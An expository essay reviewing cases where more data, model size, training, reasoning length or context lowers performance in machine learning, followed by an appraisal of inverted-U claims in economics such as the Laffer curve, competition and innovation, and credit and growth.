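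In a 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi asked whether a monotone method could also be guaranteed to reach the best possible error eventually. The question stayed open for 25 years, until Pestov showed that one could for problems with two categories. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, gave a more general construction, which implies that every PAC-learnable class of models has a monotone learner. A class is PAC-learnable if enough data brings the error close to the best in the class, whatever the source of the data.

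So learning from data doesn't make these reversals unavoidable. But the theorem shows only that some procedure could avoid them, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to. Developers get part of the benefit when they refuse to release a new model that tests worse than the old one, though this protects only the outcomes they test.

### Larger language models that score lower

Larger language models do better on most tests, but on some they do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Because it is uncommon, researchers set up a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to look for examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven tasks found through the contest.

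In one task, the model has to end the line "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". A small model that hasn't memorised the proverb has little trouble with this, but a larger one that has memorised it writes "fonder". Other tasks involve undesirable patterns in the training text, misleading examples in the prompt, or an easy question that resembles the harder one the model should answer.

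The contest's models covered only part of the curve. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the same eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained with five times as much computation as the largest in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved steadily.

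"Inverse scaling can become U-shaped" suggests that many of the tasks contain an easier distractor task, such as finishing a familiar proverb. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and the largest can recognise that the prompt asks for something else. This would explain why performance falls and then recovers as models grow, but not how large a model must be before it recovers. The paper also tested only a few sizes, so on some tasks the evidence of recovery may come from the largest model alone. Including one worked example in the prompt, or having the model reason step by step, further reduced the drop in performance.

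That last result raises the possibility that some inverse scaling comes from how people prompt the models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested this by giving 1,485 ordinary exam questions from five standard sets to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models did better on 715 of the questions, but on 115 others, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more by an average of 28 percentage points.

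Hakim suspected that the large models' long answers were introducing errors. He gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, limiting answers to 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, which shrank the gap by two-thirds. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems, but on reading comprehension the gap grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

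This result is weaker than it looks. Hakim selected the 115 problems because the large models had done badly on them, so some of the original gap was probably bad luck, and almost any change to the prompt would have narrowed it. He could have measured this effect by rewording the prompt without limiting the length of the response, but his only other condition asked for the answer alone. The large models overtook the small ones in two subjects, but those comparisons rest on 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. Their lead in mathematics was 7.7 points, or one problem in 13. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tend to ramble, and he calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound.

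Even so, luck alone would probably have lowered the small models' scores by more than 3 points. The study is reasonable evidence that long answers caused some of the errors, and therefore that part of the apparent harm from size came from using the same prompt at every size. It doesn't show that shorter answers are better in general.

### Training for too long

Longer initial training can do harm that appears only after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In their example, OLMo-1B scored lower after fine-tuning when it had initially been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

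They attribute the loss to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. As initial training continues, a given change does more damage to what the model has already learned, whether it comes from fine-tuning or from random noise. An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a turning point. Suppose that the error after T trillion tokens is 1/T, and that fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance δ and adds δ²T to the error. The total error is lowest at T = 1/δ. With δ = 0.4, the best amount of initial training is 2.5 trillion tokens, and halving δ raises it to 5 trillion.

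If this account is right, there is no fixed number of tokens beyond which more training does harm, because the limit depends on how much the model is changed afterwards. A gentler change allows longer training first, but it may also teach the model less. The comparison of OLMo versions is narrow evidence for a general rule, since it involves a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Much larger models trained on the same amount of text have far fewer tokens per parameter.

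Other reversals appear and disappear early in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how models learn to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears once. They tested checkpoints (saved copies) of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released 154 checkpoints from each training run.

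At the start of training, the models chose the right one of the two names about half the time, and then they got worse. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model scored the right name above the wrong one in only 31.7% of cases. It soon recovered and ended up close to perfect. The dip also appeared in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in all nine further runs of the smallest model with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Over the same period, the smallest model's average error in predicting ordinary text kept falling.

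Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two skills that develop at different times. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. By step 2,000, some heads had begun to copy the repeated name into the prediction, which made John more likely. Replacing these heads' output with their average output on sentences without a repeated name made the model favour Mary more. In the finished model, another head finds the repeated name and lowers that name's score. This head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000.

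In a further test, the researchers copied the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the model at its worst point and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. The average score difference between the names moved 35% of the way to its final value in this model, 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the largest. This is strong evidence that the missing skill caused much, but not all, of the dip.

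The researchers can't explain why copying develops first. They found related patterns in GPT-2 and OLMo models and in a task about comparing years, but they don't claim that the same mechanism causes them. The models are small and the sentences highly regular, so nobody knows how often more capable models go through similar dips. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, this dip spans only a few measurements, so a developer who tested less often could miss it.

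### Waiting for a recovery or changing the settings

In several of these cases, adding more of the same input eventually undoes the harm, but the amount needed varies. In the regression with 1,000 features, the error reaches a low point at 900 examples, then rises and doesn't return to that level until about 1,050. In the example with features in random order, the error doesn't drop below its starting value until the model uses 73 of the 100 features. For a language model, recovery could require training a much larger system without knowing whether performance on the task will improve again. But if Springer and colleagues are right about sensitivity, more initial training makes overtraining worse.

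Changing another setting is usually easier. A penalty on large weights removes the peak in the regression with almost no extra computation, and a limit on answer length takes one line in a prompt. But someone has to notice the problem before applying either remedy. The dip in Pythia did not show up in the average error on ordinary text, and the overtraining in OLMo-1B was found in tests run after fine-tuning, when the model had already been trained on the extra 700 billion tokens.

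## Does more reasoning or more context always help?

Reasoning models usually get more questions right when they write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. A model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate per token. Writing down intermediate results spreads a long calculation over many passes, and later passes can use the earlier results.

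Developers can also use test-time compute to sample many separate answers and take a vote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against counting this and lengthening a single reasoning chain as one "budget", because the two methods fail in different ways.

### Why more reasoning usually helps

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) treats answering as a choice among many options, where the chance of error grows as a power of the number of options. If the chance of error is 0.5% times the square root of that number, a model that picks one of 10,000 answers in a single step is wrong half the time. Four successive choices among ten options cover the same 10,000 answers, with only a 6% chance that at least one choice is wrong. But splitting the problem further, into about 13 two-way choices, raises the error to 9%, because each step adds another chance of a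 mistake.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared many prompts that asked for reasoning in different styles, such as bullet points, numbers only or Chinese. Length affected accuracy far more than style did, as long as the text was reasonably informative. Answering a question correctly also seemed to take some minimum number of tokens. In one example, with two exceptions, only the prompts that produced more tokens than this minimum led to the right answer.

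Easy questions need less reasoning than hard ones. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy levelled off at moderate amounts of computation on GSM8K and MATH-500, and at much larger amounts on the harder AIME 2025 and GPQA. However, each point on the paper's curves is a different model, so part of the rise comes from better models rather than longer reasoning.

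*FutureSim* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning-effort settings on a test of forecasting world events. Accuracy rose up to the "high" setting, but "xhigh" brought no further gain. At high effort the model also made many more tool calls, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Counting an apple and an orange

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning worsens performance. The simplest begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. In between, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either mathematical statements (about probabilities, for example) or snippets of Python code. The answer is always 2. They wrote 2,500 questions with each type of distractor and tested nine models.

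They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the imposed setup, they requested a reasoning budget, either as a maximum number of tokens or, for OpenAI's models, as a low, medium or high setting. In the natural setup, they didn't mention a budget and ranked five answers to each question by length, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* did.

| Model and distractors | Longer imposed budget | Longer natural reasoning |
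|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, mathematics | falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1, mathematics | no comparable fall | falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3, mathematics | roughly steady | weak fall |
| Claude Opus 4, Python | falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | smaller fall |
| DeepSeek R1, Python | no significant change | roughly steady |
| o3, Python | rises | rises with one distractor, unclear with more |

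Part of o3's steadiness may come from its shorter reasoning on the mathematical version, as Gema and colleagues point out.

In a second task, the models had to predict grades from data that included misleading features. With longer reasoning, some models abandoned sensible assumptions and relied on features that sounded plausible but predicted little. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. In the third task, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell with longer reasoning mainly when the models chose how long to reason. When they were given a reasoning budget, the results for five of the nine models were too noisy to show a trend.

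The same models kept their high accuracy on four ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, however long they reasoned. Longer reasoning also did little harm on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse. The reversals are real, but the researchers had to design questions to produce them, and we can't tell from the results how often users would run into one.

Newer models have since replaced all nine, and nobody seems to have published a replication on 2026 models. The GPT-5.5 result isn't a substitute, because forecasting world events is a hard task in which extra work can turn up something useful, unlike counting two pieces of fruit.

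### A long answer may be a symptom

Wrong answers tend to be long, but the length may not have caused the mistake. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* reports that models reasoned for longer on the questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. Gema and colleagues controlled for difficulty in their natural setup by comparing several answers to the same question.

Longer attempts may still be less accurate for a reason other than their length. A model may go off track in some attempts, and those may run long because the model keeps revising its reasoning. Suppose this happens in 30% of attempts, that these are always longer than the rest, and that 30% of them end in the right answer, compared with 90% of the rest. Average accuracy is 72%. If a researcher ranks five attempts by length, the shortest is right 90% of the time and the longest only 40%. This drop is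 bigger than DeepSeek R1's, even though length has no effect on accuracy in the example.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found such a gap in real models. On mathematics tests, the shortest of several answers to the same question was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one. Across all the tests, the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one. Choosing the shortest answer therefore helps whether or not length causes the difference. In the invented example, it raises accuracy from 72% to 90%, but telling the model to write less might not raise accuracy at all.

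Imposing a reasoning length gives better evidence about cause than letting the model determine it, and the two clearest results from Gema and colleagues differ when length is imposed. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both setups, so the extra length probably caused some of its errors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% only when the model determined its own reasoning length, as we would expect if confusion caused both the longer reasoning and the errors.

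But imposing a length also changes other things. The prompts that requested more reasoning used words such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", which might lead a model to look for complications. The requested budget was also only modestly correlated with the number of tokens the models wrote. Hakim's limits on answer length, which pushed toward shorter answers, have the same weakness.

The pre-registered plan in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) originally compared accuracy with the number of steps each model happened to take. Before collecting data, the researchers switched to assigning reasoning lengths at random. This at least prevents answers from being longer because the model had difficulty with the question.

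### Errors that build up over steps

One explanation for the harm is that each step is another chance to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this into a formula for a sum with T additions, which a model works through in N steps of T/N additions each. At every step the model writes down what to calculate next and then calculates it. The first part goes wrong with probability T/C, where C is the hardest problem the model's training has prepared it for. The second goes wrong with probability T/(NM), where M measures the model's capability. If the final answer is right only when every step is right, accuracy is

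A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

where α doesn't depend on N. More steps make each calculation easier but add more chances to write down the wrong one. The table takes T = 40, M = 80 and α = 1.

| Steps | Accuracy if the model always writes down the right calculation | Accuracy if it writes down a wrong one in 1% of steps (C = 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 56.3% |
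| 8 | 59.7% | 55.1% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 49.3% |
| 40 | 60.5% | 40.4% |

Calculation errors alone produce a plateau, because the risk of an error in each step shrinks in proportion to the step's size. The peak comes entirely from the 1% risk in each step, which stays the same however small the steps are.

Setting the slope of A(N) to zero gives the best number of steps:

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

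W₋₁ is the lower real branch of the Lambert W function, which solves we^w = x for w. (The paper prints a different expression inside W₋₁, which gives no real solution.) In the example, Z is −1.149 and N* is about 3.9. Doubling the model's capability M halves N* to 1.9, while doubling the number of additions raises it to 5.7. More capable models should therefore do best with fewer steps, and harder problems should need more.

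Wu and colleagues tested whether more reasoning steps help, using small GPT-2 models that they trained to add. A control token set how many additions the model did in each step, so the researchers could control the number of steps. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. It peaked at more steps for harder sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers. When the researchers trained a model further by reinforcement learning on sums with 24 additions, it settled on five steps, the most accurate option, with 96% of answers right.

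Their evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. For each model, they drew 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard mathematics questions. The best length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter version. In the largest model, accuracy at the best length was as much as 40 points higher than at the longest. But they picked the best length after seeing the results. With 60 solutions spread over many lengths, some lengths will look good by luck, which inflates the gap.

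*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also reports that the best reasoning length grows with difficulty and shrinks with model capacity, and *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a length at which accuracy peaked across a range of models and ten tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* found no single best length on AIME competition problems, because they vary so much in difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest problems could fall with longer reasoning, but without a clear peak.

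*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) gives evidence against this explanation. The model it tested correctly answered all 118 of the one-digit sums used to build the longer problems, but failed on long problems. The paper concludes that accumulating error isn't the cause. The result rules out a fixed error rate in the sums themselves, which is the part of the formula with M, but the model may still have lost its place and written down the wrong sum. The table shows that this second kind of error produces a peak.

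A more serious objection is that the formula allows no recovery from mistakes. Developers train reasoning models to check their work and backtrack, but Wu and colleagues don't model this separately. If the model in the example caught three-quarters of its wrong turns without taking extra steps, the risk per step would fall from 1% to 0.25%, and the best number of steps would rise from 3.9 to 7.4. The turning point therefore depends heavily on how well a model has learned to reason.

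In training experiments, more reasoning sometimes made small models less accurate. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that most of the small models it tested got worse at arithmetic and gave much longer answers after training on 8,000 examples of long reasoning. Accuracy gradually recovered with more examples. *TAC-CoT* (2026) found that written reasoning could help small models when the intermediate steps were correct, but that accuracy fell when the models' own errors accumulated. The loss was smaller in a model with 1 billion parameters.

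In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. Poorly trained models did worse with longer reasoning, sometimes worse than when they answered directly. The researchers then trained a model with rewards for the reasoning itself, including its consistency with the final answer, and a penalty for length. After this training, reasoning improved accuracy, but accuracy still peaked at a reasoning length that differed between models.

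### Answers that spread out

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason for longer by replacing each end-of-reasoning marker they produced with the word "Wait". On the mathematics test GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens of reasoning, 87.3% with about 1,100, and 70.3% with about 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and on two other mathematics tests.

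They argue that extra reasoning makes the answers more varied without making the reasoning better. In their simplified model, answers are numbers that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, centred at a distance D from the best answer. The reward for an answer is a bell curve of width r around the best one. The average reward is then proportional to

exp(−D² / 2(r² + s²)) / √(r² + s²)

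When the typical answer is far from the target, some spread helps because a few answers land near it, but with too much spread, fewer do. If D is the distance from the typical answer to the target and r is the width of the reward around the target, the average reward peaks when the spread s satisfies s² = D² − r². With r = 1 and D = 3, the best spread is about 2.8. If D is smaller than r, any extra spread lowers the reward.

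The measurements partly fit this explanation. On GSM8K, the entropy of the smallest model's answers, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. It then rose to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model scored without any added "Wait".

Ghosal and colleagues go further and call the early gains an illusion, but their data don't establish this. Variety and accuracy both changed as the reasoning got longer, so the change in variety may not have caused the change in accuracy. Rechecking an answer once may correct some mistakes, while rechecking it many times may replace right answers with wrong ones. The theory also applies only if typical answers are far from the target, but this model already answered more than four-fifths of the GSM8K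 questions correctly. Raising the randomness of the sampling without adding reasoning would be a more direct test. If variety alone produced the gains, they should appear then too.

The fall at great length is better supported, because the researchers imposed the length and the drop was large. But a model forced past its own stopping point is in a situation that was rare in its training. This may explain why Ghosal and colleagues found a reversal on GSM8K and Gema and colleagues did not. Gema and colleagues tested larger models and asked them to reason for longer, but didn't force them to continue after they had finished.

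*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning doesn't improve results by itself. Extra computation helps when it produces different and relevant lines of reasoning and there is a reliable way to choose among them.

### Irrelevant material and retrieved passages

A third explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use material it should ignore. Gema and colleagues read the reasoning on the counting questions and found that the models often considered the distractors first, then the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The reasoning seemed aimed at using every piece of information in the prompt, an approach that works well on most exam questions.

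Irrelevant material alone isn't always enough to lower accuracy. Accuracy held up on four arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant information to ordinary problems. Distractors made of mathematical statements and those made of Python code also affected the same model differently. When the researchers framed the counting question as a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors. They suggest that o3 had associated the familiar framing with a hard problem, and that the added distractors made the framing harder to recognise.

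The same trade-off arises when developers add context to a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* that many models' answers improved and then got worse as the number of passages grew. They traced much of the harm to "hard negatives", passages that resemble the right one but don't contain the answer.

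An invented example shows how the peak arises. Suppose the search system ranks the needed passage first in half of cases, second in a quarter, third in an eighth, and so on. Each passage in the prompt also has a 3% chance of misleading the model. With one passage, the model answers correctly 49% of the time. This rises to 83% with five passages, then drops to 74% with 10 and 54% with 20. The first five passages have a 97% chance of including the needed one, so later passages add almost nothing except risk. The peak would come later if the model were better at ignoring misleading passages, or if the search system were worse and more often ranked the needed passage far down the list.

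### Repeating a word

The effect of adding context can also reverse when all of the context is relevant. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put 1 to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a prompt and measured the probability that a language model would produce that noun. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies in the three models tested this way. When the model instead had to fill a gap in a new sentence that followed the copies, the probability typically rose to an early peak and then fell as copies were added.

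Wang reports this second pattern in all 13 models tested, but the statistic behind that count is weak. For each noun, Wang took the highest of its probabilities at 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 copies and calculated the percentage drop from that peak to the value at 30. Because the peak can itself be at 30, the drop can't be negative, and it is zero only if the noun's probability is highest at 30. A positive average therefore shows only that some nouns peaked earlier. For the model SmolLM2-1.7B, the average drop was 14%, even though the probability averaged over all nouns was still highest at 30 copies.

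The averaged curves are better evidence, although Wang treats them as secondary. They peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. The falls varied in size. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability fell from 22.3% with three copies to 6.5% with 30, while in OLMo-2-1B it fell only from 3.9% to 3.3%. In tests of Spanish, Chinese, German and French, 30 of 42 averaged curves peaked before the end of the range.

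Thirty copies were still far better than none. In the four models Wang examined more closely, the noun's probability was between 4% and 26% after 30 copies and below 0.1% when Wang deleted them or replaced them with 30 copies of an unrelated word. Cutting the copies from 30 to three clearly raised the probability in two of these models and lowered it in a third, OLMo-2-7B, where the probability peaked at ten copies.

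Wang notes that retrieval systems often place several passages about the same person or thing in one prompt, which repeats names and sometimes whole answers. But real passages surround each repetition with other words, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the effect may not carry over to every retrieval system. A developer can check a particular system by removing duplicate passages and comparing the answers.

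## How well do the economic examples hold up?

Unlike developers, economists can rarely change one setting and run the same system again. They have to compare countries, industries or decades that also differ in other ways, or calculate the answer from a model. Four well-known inverted Us in economics are tax revenue against the tax rate, innovation against competition, growth against credit, and employment in an industry against automation.

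### Tax rates and revenue

The Laffer curve plots a government's revenue against a tax rate. It is named after the economist Arthur Laffer, who remarked at a dinner in 1974 that two tax rates always raise the same amount. A wage tax of 0% raises nothing, and one of 100% raises almost nothing because hardly anyone would work for no take-home pay. Revenue must therefore peak somewhere in between.

A simple formula locates the peak. Suppose that at tax rate t, the tax base (the income people report) is proportional to (1 − t)^ε. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the base grows when the share of income that people keep grows by 1%. Revenue is then t(1 − t)^ε, and the slope of its logarithm is

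1/t − ε/(1 − t)

Revenue peaks at a tax rate of t = 1/(1 + ε), which is 67% for ε = 0.5 and 80% for ε = 0.25. The curve is flat near the peak. With ε = 0.5, tax rates of 50% and about 80% each raise 92% of the maximum revenue.

Economists also ask what share of the revenue lost to a small tax cut growth in the tax base recovers. In this formula, the share is εt/(1 − t). It reaches 100% at the revenue peak, and at higher tax rates a tax cut raises revenue.

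Trabandt and Uhlig (2009), in *How Far Are We From The Slippery Slope?*, calculated the curve for the United States and 14 European Union countries. In their model, households choose how much to work and save, and the government returns extra revenue to them as cash transfers. They took the starting tax rates from data for 1995 to 2007, changed one rate at a time, and compared total tax revenue after the economy had fully adjusted.

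| Tax | Actual rate | Rate at the peak | Extra revenue at the peak | Share of a small cut that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, US | 28% | 63% | 30% | 32% |
| Labour, EU-14 | 41% | 62% | 8% | 54% |
| Capital, US | 36% | 63% | 6% | 51% |
| Capital, EU-14 | 33% | 48% | 1% | 79% |

The journal version, *The Laffer curve revisited* (2011), gives the same revenue gains and self-financing shares.

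Where the peak falls depends heavily on how strongly people adjust their working hours when wages change. Across the range of responses that Trabandt and Uhlig tried, US labour tax revenue peaked at tax rates from 52% to 72%, and the extra revenue ranged from 14% to 47%. Adding skills to the model, so that people who work less also learn less, moved both economies close to the peak. In their preferred version, the EU-14 was at the peak.

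The location of the peak also depends on the choice of formula. In the simple formula, a self-financing share of 32% at a tax rate of 28% implies that ε is about 0.82 and the peak is at 55%. The full model has the same share at the same rate, but its peak is at 63%.

Trabandt and Uhlig found no country past its revenue peak for labour taxes, although Sweden and Denmark could gain at most about 1% in revenue by raising them. For capital taxes, they put both countries past the peak. Denmark taxed capital at 51%, while they estimated that revenue peaked at 30% if every country had the same preferences and technology, or 35% if these were fitted to each country. Belgium, at 42%, was past the peak under the first assumption and just short of it under the second.

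Even for Denmark, moving to the peak would raise total revenue by only about 1%. The curve is this flat because two effects nearly cancel. Receipts from the capital tax keep rising well past the current rate, but people invest less, which lowers wages and therefore receipts from the labour tax. Lower investment takes years to reduce wages fully. When Trabandt and Uhlig included the revenue collected during this adjustment, a permanent surprise increase in the US capital tax always raised revenue, because the government could tax capital that people had already accumulated. They still consider the long-run curve a better guide to policy, because surprise tax increases are rare and people who expect an increase hide income or move it abroad.

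All of these results are calculations from a model. Trabandt and Uhlig didn't observe revenue falling after a tax increase, and their basic model overestimates how many hours Europeans work. They warn that the tax rate that raises the most revenue is not necessarily the best one for the public.

Revenue from Trabandt and Uhlig's consumption tax has no peak. Suppose a household earns 1 for each unit of work and chooses to work 0.5 units under either a 50% labour tax or a 100% consumption tax. The labour tax collects 0.25, which is its maximum. The consumption tax collects 0.5, and its revenue keeps rising towards 1 as the rate increases. Trabandt and Uhlig call the difference a matter of accounting, because the household pays consumption tax again when it spends the transfer it receives from the government. A 100% consumption tax also doubles shop prices, so revenue of 0.5 buys only what 0.25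 would have bought without the tax. Measured by what it buys, consumption tax revenue also peaks, at a rate of 100%.

A peak in wage-tax revenue is therefore close to certain, and US labour taxes in those years were probably below it. The evidence that a particular country would collect more by cutting a tax is much weaker. In these results, that happens only for a few capital taxes, and the gains are tiny and depend on the details of the model.

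### Competition and innovation

Competition can encourage innovation or discourage it. A firm that is level with its rivals can escape competition by inventing something better, and the fiercer the competition, the more it gains by escaping. A firm that has fallen behind innovates to catch up, but fiercer competition reduces the profit it can make once it has caught up. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, put both incentives into one model and tested it on British firms.

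Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A leader earns profit π and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms each earn (1 − Δ)π, where Δ measures competition and runs from 0.5, where they collude and split a leader's profit, to 1, where competition eliminates their profit. A laggard can also copy the leader for free, at rate h. Leaders do no research, because if one advanced, the laggard would immediately copy its previous technology and stay one step behind.

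If research costs half the square of its rate and firms don't discount the future, level firms and laggards do research at the rates

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

More competition raises n₀ and lowers n₋₁. The table uses π = 0.2 and h = 0.2, and its last column includes advances that laggards make by copying.

| Competition (Δ) | Research by each level firm | Research by a laggard | Share of time firms are level | Total rate of innovation |
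|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 43% | 0.496 |
| 0.75 | 0.383 | 0.183 | 33% | 0.511 |
| 1.00 | 0.463 | 0.146 | 27% | 0.504 |

The total peaks because competition also changes the mix of industries. When level firms do more research, one of them soon pulls ahead, and when laggards do less, they take longer to catch up. Industries therefore spend more of their time with a discouraged laggard. The peak in majority voting arose in a similar way, from the mix of easy and hard questions.

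However, the theory's formulas produce a peak only if h is between about 0.19√π and 0.66√π. With less copying, innovation falls throughout as competition increases, and with more copying it rises throughout. Any peak is also shallow, with innovation rising by at most about 10% before it and falling by at most about 6% after it.

The curve in the British data is much steeper. Aghion and colleagues used 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by c, which is 1 minus the average profit margin. After adjusting for industry and year, they estimated that the logarithm of patents follows 387.46c − 204.55c². This peaks at c = 0.947, or a profit margin of about 5%, close to the median in the data. Between the peak and perfect competition (c = 1), the fitted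 number of patents falls by 44%. The theory explains the shape of the curve better than its height, though the sizes needn't match, because the model allows a lead of only one step and its Δ isn't the same measure as c.

Innovation could also affect competition, since a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, including the European single market and Margaret Thatcher's privatisations. The estimated curve hardly changed. The model also correctly predicted that the technological gap between firms would be wider in more competitive industries. The researchers again found an inverted U when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant.

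In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted the result. He argued that the dots in the published chart seemed to flatten out and that the quadratic formula might have created the fall. A commenter on the post showed how easily this can happen by fitting a quadratic to the logarithm of x for x from 1 to 100. The fitted curve peaked at about 82, even though the logarithm never stops rising.

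Gelman then found the data online and tested his suspicion. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he fitted a "hinge", two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, whose right-hand side can rise, stay flat or fall. The right-hand side fell in all 4,000 curves he simulated from the fitted model. The original chart was misleading because it showed the raw data beside a curve adjusted for differences between industries. Without that adjustment, the data contain no clear peak. The evidence for the inverted U therefore comes from changes within industries over time. Gelman had earlier worried that such changes might only reflect parallel trends in patents and profits.

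He concluded that the paper was right, with some luck, about the statistical pattern, but he didn't accept that it showed how competition affects innovation. Many patents contain little innovation, and a profit margin isn't the same thing as competition. Some of the data also puzzled him, such as the large number of patents in the furniture industry.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the pattern elsewhere. Aamir Hashmi reported in 2013 that in American data, innovation declined mildly as competition increased. Juan Correa had reported in 2012 that the British relationship itself was unstable, positive in the early years and absent later. The model can accommodate the American result because it predicts different shapes for industries with different amounts of copying. But because it allows a rise, a fall or a peak, it gives forecasters little help unless someone first measures how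 much copying occurs in the industry.

### Credit and growth

Banks and other lenders help an economy grow by collecting savings and directing them to promising firms. But a very large financial sector may also inflate bubbles, cause crises and attract talented people who would have been more productive elsewhere. In *Too Much Finance?* (2012; published in a journal in 2015), Arcand, Berkes and Panizza estimated that more credit starts to reduce growth when lending to households and firms reaches about 100% of GDP.

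Arcand, Berkes and Panizza later repeated the test in *Too Much Finance Redux* (2026), using data from 1960 to 2019. They ran the same regression for every possible starting year to avoid relying on one choice of period. In comparisons of growth between countries over 20 years, the turning point was between 70% and 120% of GDP. In one set of regressions, it was 72% for 1970–1989 and 120% for 2000–2019.

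The estimated loss of growth past the peak is small for most countries. In the formula for 2000–2019, average annual growth is lower by 0.000142 percentage points times the square of the distance from the peak. A country with credit at 150% of GDP would lose about 0.13 points of growth a year compared with one at 120%. The country with the most credit, at 187%, would lose about 0.6 points.

William Cline of the Peterson Institute for International Economics raised the best-known objection in 2015, arguing in *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion?* that the fall might be an artefact. He ran the same kind of regression with doctors, telephones and research technicians in place of finance, and found that too many of each appeared to reduce growth. He concluded, as quoted in the South China Morning Post, that anyone who doesn't believe this about doctors and telephones should be suspicious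 of the result for finance.

The likely reason is that rich countries tend to grow more slowly than countries that are catching up, and they also have more of almost everything. To see how this could produce a peak, suppose poor countries grow by 1% a year, middle-income countries by 3% and rich countries by 1.5%, for reasons unrelated to lending. If their credit is 20%, 60% and 140% of GDP, a quadratic through the three points peaks at 84%. The researchers adjust for income, but they assume that growth changes linearly with its logarithm, which would leave some of this hump unexplained. Growth could then appear to peak at some level of any other quantity that rises with income.

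Arcand, Berkes and Panizza (2015), in *Too Much Finance or Statistical Illusion*, replied that their result was robust but accepted that the causes needed more work. They used methods that don't assume a quadratic and still rejected a curve that only rises. This answers the complaint that a quadratic forces a peak to appear. It answers the point about doctors and telephones less well, because a more flexible curve would also follow a hump caused by income.

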